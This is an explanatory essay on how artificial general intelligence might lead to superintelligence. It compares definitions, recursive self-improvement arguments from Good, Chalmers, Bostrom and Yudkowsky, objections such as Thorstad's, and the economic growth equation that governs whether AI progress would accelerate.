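# The step from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, and why its effects are hard to model

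## What counts as AGI and what counts as superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. Many researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence. Some expect this to happen quickly, because an AI that can do AI research could help build a better AI, which would then be even better at that research. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965.

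The size of the step from AGI to superintelligence depends first on the definitions of the two terms, and researchers define them quite differently.

### Where AGI begins

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It takes this threshold from a scale that Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), also mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. The scale rates a general system by the minimum performance it reaches on most non-physical tasks, so excelling at a few tasks does not raise its level.

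| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | Name for a general system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Emerging AGI |
| 2 | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI |
| 3 | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert AGI |
| 4 | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Exceptional AGI |
| 5 | Better than every human | Artificial superintelligence |

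From Level 2 upwards, AI systems are compared with adults who already have the skill being tested. For a test of English writing, only people who are literate and fluent in English count. For the kind of work that produces better AI, "median skilled adult" is a much higher bar than "median person", because the median person cannot program a computer or train a neural network. Genewein and colleagues treat the two bars as equivalent, which leaves it unclear how good their AGI would be at AI research.

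Other well-known definitions fall at different levels of the scale. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of the time were already AGI because they could handle so many topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues put that definition at Level 1. They put the definition of Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term, at Level 2: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Morris and colleagues place at Level 4. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that uses a well-educated adult as the standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI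 will have achieved AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits.

People who announce that AGI has arrived often don't say what standard they are using. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, AGI had already arrived about three years earlier. To meet the standard in OpenAI's own charter, Huang and Brockman would need to show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

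### Where superintelligence begins

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term for any mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition doesn't specify how much better the mind must be, or whether to compare it with one person or with many people working together. Level 5 on the scale above makes the comparison with individuals, and the system must outperform every one of them.

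Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably outperform such a group on virtually any task and be at least ten times as fast. A group of 30,000 experts, for example, would put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the machine would have to produce something better within a year.

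People become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human performance keeps moving unless it fixes the technology people can use. Without such limits, a large enough group with enough time could build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem, so no machine could ever count as superhuman. Limiting the group to 2010 technology and ten years rules this out. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter standard, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They rejected it partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role, when people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

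A system that matched human experts in every field, without surpassing them in any, is hard to classify under these definitions. No person comes close to such breadth, and Genewein and colleagues think the system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. On the five-level scale, it would still be an AGI.

"Superintelligence" is now also used much more loosely to mean AI in general, regardless of how capable a system is. In 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX made the same switch on earnings calls, according to a CNBC report described in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*.

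These definitions concern what a system can do, while alignment concerns what it tries to do. An AI is aligned when it reliably pursues what its developers or operators intend. Developers, operators and everyone else may want different things, so it matters whose intentions are meant. An AI that reliably carries out one government's plans is aligned with that government but may be a serious danger to its rivals. Bostrom argued that, in principle, virtually any level of intelligence can be combined with virtually any final goal. If he is right, a system's capability level is no evidence that it is aligned. Capability level also doesn't determine how much freedom a system has. Morris and colleagues note that a developer might build an AGI and choose not to let it act autonomously.

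### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom also distinguished three possible forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

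The forms suit different tasks. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person working ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. Collective intelligence works best on problems that split into parts. Bostrom thought, however, that each form could eventually create the others, so all three could accomplish the same things.

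For AI, speed and numbers depend largely on hardware. Genewein and colleagues list several advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with computing power. Digital systems can take in and produce information very quickly, and today's language models can read several books in seconds. More computing power can also speed up their internal processing by running each step faster or running more steps in parallel. Bostrom estimated that digital components work about ten million times faster than neurons. A digital system can also have far more working memory than a human, and it can move to a better computer when one becomes available.

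The largest difference between an AI and a human expert may be that the AI can be copied. Training a human expert takes decades and yields one expert. Once an AI has learned a specialism, its operator can duplicate it exactly, including its memory, then start thousands of copies when there is demand and pause them afterwards. The copies can also learn from each other by replaying recorded experience, and identical copies can pool the numerical adjustments through which a neural network learns.

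Digital systems also have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy, and that watching a recording of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to make good ones. They also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world partly because they can communicate so little at a time. Machines with much greater bandwidth might never need such models, and so might not develop them. It is unclear whether training on human writing makes up for this.

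These advantages are driven by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. An algorithm that achieves the same result with half the computation has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. Each of the three factors is uncertain, and the errors compound, so the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

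### Why the starting point changes the length of the step

The length of the step from AGI to superintelligence depends on how AGI is defined. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI reaches the level of the median person in some year, the level of an expert AI researcher four years later, and superintelligence two years after that. The step takes six years if AGI means matching the median person, but two if it means matching an expert AI researcher.

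The higher bar for AGI also goes with a shorter step to superintelligence because recursive self-improvement requires systems that can do AI research, which most people cannot do. An AGI that matches the median person in every respect would be useful in many jobs but would add little to the work of a leading AI laboratory. An AGI defined as an expert researcher could contribute from its first day. Copying widens the difference. Hundreds of thousands of copies of an expert researcher would resemble the large expert group in the Google DeepMind test, at least in that one field and if they could coordinate well. The same number of copies of a median person would not, since many important problems do not break into pieces that a non-expert can solve.

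This reasoning assumes that AI passes the median level before it reaches the expert level, which may not happen. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI, even by their median standard, to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. If AI becomes strong at AI research early, recursive self-improvement could begin before any system qualifies as AGI.

### Uneven abilities

Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose to measure it by taking a model's score on a task, subtracting the human average and dividing by the standard deviation of human scores. In their example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on the AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. This puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the average,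 or in roughly the top 3 per cent of a group that the paper treats as experts. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual reasoning, it scored 41 per cent against a human average of 64.2 per cent, which puts it in roughly the bottom 16 per cent.

It is hard to say whether such a model falls above or below a "median person" line. Its average across the two tests is above the human mean, but it fails one of them badly. Scores can also change quickly. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75 per cent on the same visual test, above the human average. Two tests are far too few to characterise a model, and the paper presents them only to illustrate the method.

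Newer models are much stronger but still hard to classify, partly because their results can depend on software outside the model. AGI Society reports GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard testing software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also describes memory as a weakness, with models such as ChatGPT strong in mathematics and general knowledge but poor at storing long-term memories.

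A dispute in November 2026 shows how readily people can treat a single outstanding result as evidence of superintelligence. A mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's Claude model. Mathematicians were still checking the proof when *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported it, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* described a more modest result, an improved bound on a related problem, and said the hypothesis remained unsolved. Elon Musk nonetheless declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) recounts.

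Even a correct proof would not meet any of the definitions of superintelligence above, because they all require breadth. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins better than any scientist, and nobody calls it a general intelligence. LeCun's reply is less decisive about AGI than it sounds. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave physical skills out of their requirements, so a system that cannot drive a car could still be an AGI. The 20 hours of practice are a better objection, because their definition does require the ability to learn new skills.

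Better tests would help, but they are difficult to build. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests do not cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The problem gets worse above the human level, where, according to Genewein and colleagues, no one has yet worked out how to measure general intelligence.

### Distance in capability and distance in time

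Definitions of AGI and superintelligence can fix the distance in capability between them, but not how long it takes to cover. That time depends on both how fast effective compute grows and how much capability the growth adds. Genewein and colleagues contrast two possibilities. If every equal gain in capability requires another tenfold increase in effective compute, then tenfold growth each year produces the same modest gain each year, and a wide gap takes a long time to close. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially, and the same gap might close in a few years. Recursive self-improvement could shorten the time further by raising the growth rate.

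The remaining gap could also be small but take a long time to close. Raj reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that models no longer lack the intelligence to greatly surpass people in every field, and that what they now lack is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". If he is right, a machine that already had the necessary intelligence could still spend years acquiring the rest, because a six-month laboratory experiment takes six months even when a very intelligent system designs it.

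## The argument that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence

I. J. Good stated the argument in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The term now usually means years of AI progress happening within months or less. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left it implicit that the process repeats. The first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building AI than the one before.

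Good's machine is already a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, and would be at Level 5 on the Google DeepMind scale. His argument explains why a superintelligence might keep improving, but not why AGI would lead to superintelligence. An AGI exactly as capable as the people who built it could also build an AGI, but expecting something better to follow soon requires a further reason.

### From AGI to something better

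The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
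3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a natural disaster or a decision to halt AI research.

Chalmers argued that AI would lead to AI+ because people will probably build AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents have no easy way to adjust it to get a more intelligent child. Machine learning looks much more extendible. Genewein and colleagues note that the performance of AI models has often improved predictably as developers added computing power, data and model size. But the first AGI might arrive just as the method used to build it stops yielding improvements,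 and Genewein and colleagues think parts of the current approach may be nearing their limits.

The people who built the AGI can extend the method they used, so an AGI that only matched the median person could still have a superhuman successor, even if it did no AI research itself.

Getting from AI+ to AI++ depends on recursive self-improvement. Chalmers relied on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build an AI that is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are, that AI can build one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 25 steps the latest system would be almost 11 times as intelligent as people, if intelligence can be measured on a scale that makes such percentages meaningful.

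Without the thesis, superintelligence might never arrive even if every machine improved on its maker. Suppose the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the previous one. Intelligence would keep rising, but never to more than about 21 per cent above the human level.

Chalmers gave only brief support for the thesis. He pointed out that fairly small differences between people, such as between Alan Turing and an average person, lead to large differences in what they design. That is some evidence of high returns to intelligence within the human range, but much weaker evidence about the twentieth machine in the series, which would face design problems no person has worked on. Chalmers also gave a version that avoids measuring intelligence. It needs only some ability that lets a system create successors with more of that ability, provided that other important abilities rise with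 it.

### Which premise makes the step short

Chalmers's argument specifies how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI only with the words "soon after", by which he meant within decades. Someone could accept all three premises and still expect the step to take several decades.

Arguments for a much shorter step often start from a thought experiment that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used in the 1990s. Suppose researchers are programs running on computers, and they need two years of work to double the speed of those computers. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

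Real hardware would break this pattern early. If a factory needs six months to make a new chip, every doubling takes at least six months, however fast the researchers think. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time". He shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, though progress could still be extremely fast even if it doesn't.

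Current versions of the argument concentrate on software partly because each round of improvement takes less time in software than in hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software feedback loop from two slower loops that run through chip technology and chip production. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can put an improved AI system to work on further research almost immediately, whereas new hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction.

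Bostrom put the question of speed into an equation in *Superintelligence*:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles, intelligence grows twice as fast, unless recalcitrance doubles too, in which case the rate stays the same. People supply most of the effort at first, but at a point Bostrom called the "crossover", the system itself begins to supply most of it. From then on, each gain in intelligence also raises the optimisation power.

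The equation is close to a definition, because recalcitrance is just the effort that a given improvement takes, so it can't show by itself that the step would be fast. Bostrom also needed recalcitrance to stay low around the human level. He gave several reasons why it might, though he had no measurements of it. A single missing insight might hold AI back for years, and finding it could then take AI from well below the human level to well above it. There might already be enough computers to run the first human-level program in huge numbers or at great speed. A machine that had learned to read with understanding could also quickly absorb most of what people have written. Bostrom thought that a "fast" takeoff lasting days or less, or a "moderate" one lasting months or years, was more likely than a slow one lasting decades.

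Yudkowsky asked for such measurements in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He described the issue as one of returns on reinvestment. An AI uses some of its cognitive work to improve its own hardware or algorithms, and can then do more cognitive work. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission causes more than one further fission on average and dies out if each causes fewer than one.

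Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns came from human evolution. Brains roughly quadrupled in size from those of chimpanzee-like ancestors over a few million years, and natural selection kept favouring larger ones, so the benefits of more brain apparently did not shrink sharply. He also discussed contrary evidence, such as the growing effort that scientists and engineers need for each advance. He replied that human researchers have had the same brains throughout, whereas an AI's research could improve the AI itself. Both points are reasonable, but brain evolution is distant evidence about software, and it did not involve apes using their larger brains to design better ones.

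### Copying a human-level researcher

In a simpler version of the argument than Good's or Yudkowsky's, a developer trains one AI that can do the work of an expert AI researcher, runs many copies of it at high speed, and organises them as a laboratory. Good's and Yudkowsky's arguments can give the impression that everything depends on a single program rewriting its own code, but here no copy has to understand or modify itself, or be more intelligent than a good human researcher. Leopold Aschenbrenner adds, in the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that only AI research has to be automated for this to begin. The AI could still be bad at most other jobs, such as plumbing.

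Chan and colleagues estimate how large the AI research workforce could be. AI models process text in small units called tokens, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about one human working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

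The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems. Even if it cost a hundred times as much, the central figure would still be 200,000. The estimate also assumes that the AI researchers would use all the computing power that OpenAI uses to run its models, leaving none for customers.

It is harder to say how much faster AI would improve with 20 million researchers, because they would duplicate one another's work and some problems have to be solved in sequence. Chan and colleagues also note that a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They argue that, in the reverse case, progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked a tenth as fast. This comparison is less convincing for the number of researchers than for their speed. A company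 that lost nine-tenths of its staff would keep its best people on its best ideas, while a company that grew tenfold would have to start on weaker ones. Making the existing researchers think ten times faster would not give them more colleagues to coordinate with.

Good organisation could recover some of what is lost. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, so a company of AIs might need far fewer layers of management. But human groups are intelligent partly because their members specialise in different things, and it is unclear whether copies of one model could achieve the same by starting with different instructions.

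Adding a large workforce once would give a single speed-up. But if the copies make AI software more efficient, the same computers can run more copies, creating a feedback loop. According to Chan and colleagues, once AI research is fully automated, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

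Ord calls this a "labour explosion", since the researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on making better AIs whenever that was more useful. But a model of the copying argument can predict explosive growth without predicting anything more intelligent than an expert. Such a workforce would also have to excel in fields other than AI research to count as a superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues' standard.

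Technologies have helped to improve themselves before. Better computer chips, for instance, run better chip-design software, but this has not led to explosive progress. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see today's AI-assisted research the same way, as a change comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Chan and colleagues reply that AI could take over a growing share of the research itself. A chip-design program speeds up some of an engineer's work, but the engineer must still do the rest. If AI did all of the research, each software advance would speed up the whole process.

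### Four pathways to superintelligence

Recursive self-improvement is one of four pathways to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. The others are scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, and combining many AGIs into a group. All four could happen at once, and progress on one could speed up the rest.

Scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and usually larger models, could produce a superintelligence even if no AI ever did AI research. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than the first AGI, and they find it hard to deny that this would be the step from AGI to superintelligence. The length of the step would then depend on how long companies could keep adding chips, energy and money.

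New paradigms are the least predictable pathway. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's methods are not enough even for AGI, with better long-term memory and the ability to keep learning among the missing pieces. They treat those as developments of the current approach, whereas a paradigm shift would be something like a completely new architecture. Researchers would probably look hardest for one after existing methods had stalled, so a period with little progress would not rule out a sudden jump later.

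In the group pathway, AGIs might form fully automated companies, or trade services in markets that nobody designed as a single system. Such a group could solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, much as a research institute can do work that no single scientist could. The copying argument is a special case in which the members are copies of one researcher and they produce better AI.

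Genewein and colleagues also divide recursive improvement into three kinds, each with a counterpart in human history. AI can improve the design of AI, including its algorithms and chips, which corresponds to genetic evolution. It can produce proofs, papers, software tools and other data for later systems to learn from, which corresponds to culture. AIs can also divide labour and specialise, which frees resources for a larger group with more specialists. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to hunt and farm for food, even with access to every earlier physics text.

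An AI could also improve by learning from data it generates itself, even if nobody improves its design. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero kept the same basic design while it reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games. But the rules of those games provide a quick and reliable way to tell who has won. Genewein and colleagues think that recursive improvement may stall where AIs have no equally fast and reliable way to tell whether a result is good. A new theory of economic growth, for example, is harder to check than a mathematical proof or a computer program.

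### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, through growth that keeps accelerating for a long time. He argues that such growth is so unusual that the claim needs very strong evidence, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it.

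One of Thorstad's reasons is that ideas become harder to find. Engineers have kept doubling the density of computer chips, but economists found that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, a more capable AI would also face harder problems, and its extra ability might only keep progress at the old rate. Thorstad adds that the slowest part of a process can hold back the rest, and that energy and physical space limit any kind of growth.

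He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. In areas such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. How much this weakens the argument for superintelligence depends on how performance is measured. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Nobody has a scale for general intelligence that would settle whether its growth is better described as linear or exponential.

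Genewein and colleagues cite Thorstad and agree that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, is a strong assumption. They expect limits to turn any such growth into an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows where the curve would flatten. They also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. Ord similarly doubts that anyone in the field takes mathematical models' predictions of infinite growth literally. He suggests that such a model could be wrong about the end of the process and still be right while AI capability rises by many orders of magnitude.

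These replies answer the objection about physical limits fairly well, since a limit far above the human level would not prevent superintelligence. They are weaker against the objection that ideas get harder to find, because that could slow progress from the start. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* responds that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so software progress might keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of hardware. Researchers disagree about whether such improvements would be large enough to outweigh the added difficulty. Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes an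 economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

### The September 2026 paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues is the most prominent recent statement of the argument. Its more than 20 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *Hinton, Bengio and AI lab scientists warn of an intelligence explosion* that they wrote in a personal capacity. Some work at companies trying to automate AI research, which gives them inside knowledge and an interest in how people see the technology.

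Their argument adds the feedback loop to the copying argument. As AI systems get better and faster, they expand the effective research workforce, which then builds systems that expand it further. The process accelerates if research labour grows fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns, a condition they write as r > 1. They limit the main claim to software improvements, without better or more chips.

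The claim is also weaker than some headlines suggest. Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion is possible and that the evidence for it is preliminary, sometimes mixed and sometimes indirect. They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to one that is consistent with what is known so far. Many other futures are also consistent with it, including some in which progress stays steady. They say productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, although they think newer systems are probably getting close.

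Their evidence is stronger for some obstacles than for others. They have numerical estimates for diminishing returns, with wide margins of error, and they find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process. They have no direct data on how much slow steps such as long training runs would matter, or on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion by the speed of AI progress, so it would not have to end in superintelligence. They think it could quickly produce systems that surpass human experts in most fields. They add that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and that progress in subjects such as biology may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

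Other writers make a much stronger claim. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a version in which human-level AI leads, in under a year, to what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In this version, AI first automates its own software research, then within months invents a way to learn as efficiently as people do, which lets it pick up other fields from very little real-world data. Inventing such a method goes well beyond the copying argument, because a workforce that is excellent at writing and testing software might still be unable to find one quickly, or at all.

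### Logical and empirical steps

Chalmers's argument is logically valid, so anyone who accepts his premises must accept the conclusion. Most of his premises, like most of those in the copying argument, are claims about how the world works.

| Step | Logical or empirical? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| An AGI can do AI research | Logical if AGI means matching expert AI researchers, otherwise empirical | The AGI matches only the median person |
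| Its developer can run a very large number of copies | Empirical | Each copy is too expensive to run |
| More and faster researchers speed up AI progress | Empirical | The copies duplicate work or wait for experiments |
| Each improvement makes possible another that is at least as large | Empirical | Ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them |
| Enough improvements of at least a fixed size will pass any given level | Logical | It can't fail while the improvements continue |
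| All of this takes months or a few years | Empirical | Each round of improvement takes too long |

The fast version of the argument fails if AI turns out to be poor at research or if each improvement is smaller than the last. Superintelligence could still arrive later, because people could keep extending the methods that produced AGI.

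## The growth equation that decides whether progress accelerates

Once AI does all AI research, a growing workforce speeds up progress, while ideas that get harder to find slow it down. Economists who study innovation already had an equation for this kind of trade-off, and most analyses of a software-driven intelligence explosion use some version of it:

*growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)*

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well parallel work adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41 per cent faster, because they duplicate some of each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast each time software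 efficiency doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as software efficiency, A, rises, so a company has to keep hiring to maintain a steady pace. Each doubling of its workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and each doubling of software efficiency divides it by 2^β, so one doubling of the workforce offsets λ/β doublings of software efficiency. This ratio, called the returns to research, or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The input is cumulative because doubling the staff does not immediately double software efficiency.

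Full automation removes the need to hire. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

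### Ten doublings

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes a time T. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before it. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient, and the time they take depends heavily on β:

| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 13% shorter | 0.29T | 5.8T |
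| 1 | 1 | The same | T | 10T |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 19% longer | 4.8T | 24.6T |

If T were six months, the ten doublings would take just under three years in the first case, five years in the second and more than 12 in the third. The first three doublings differ much less, taking 2.6T, 3T and 3.6T, so an outside observer might need several doublings to tell which case they were in.

r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. Chan and colleagues consider a case where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. They start from an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

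The λ in this example is surprisingly high. A value above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, yet Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort as one of the things that should hold a larger workforce back. If λ were 0.6 and β were lowered to keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of 17 months. An estimate of r is therefore of little use for predicting how long the step to superintelligence would take without an estimate of λ.

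### Why the equation predicts infinity

When β is 0.8, the doublings take T, then 0.87T, then 0.76T, and so on. These times shrink quickly enough that their sum never exceeds about 7.7T. In the model, software efficiency therefore doubles infinitely many times by about 7.7T, when it becomes infinite. Mathematicians call a point like this a singularity.

Growth is hyperbolic if it approaches infinity at a finite date. Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant and the quantity is finite on every date. In this model, any value of r even slightly above 1 leads to a singularity. With λ at 1 and β at 0.99, the singularity arrives after about 145T.

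Real software efficiency can't become infinite. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware has a maximum speed, so even an unlimited number of researchers could not make unlimited progress in a finite time. The equation also leaves out the generation time that Ord describes. Economists have tested models of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, which is far slower than an intelligence explosion.

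A task also requires some minimum amount of computation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives the example of a basic calculator, which will never match a top human expert whatever software it runs. As software approaches such a limit, r has to fall below 1, and growth that had been accelerating starts to slow.

### What past research says about r

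Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. The best-known work on this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that research productivity has fallen in many fields, including farming and drug development. Thorstad's 18-fold figure for computer chips comes from this paper.

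The 18-fold increase in research effort is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than people often assume. It amounts to a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times over the same period, which makes r for chips roughly 5. Falling research productivity means that β is above zero, but the models that predict an explosion also assume this. The chip researchers were people, and their number did not double every time the chips improved, so progress in chips did not explode.

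However, Chan and colleagues note that Bloom's team measured research input in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. Only labour grows in a software-driven explosion, so the relevant r is lower than 5. Chips are also an unusually favourable case, and Davidson and Houlden say returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software.

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gave an early estimate of the returns to research on AI software. Its best data came from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson relied heavily on Epoch's work in their 2025 report for Forethought, where they argued that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation.

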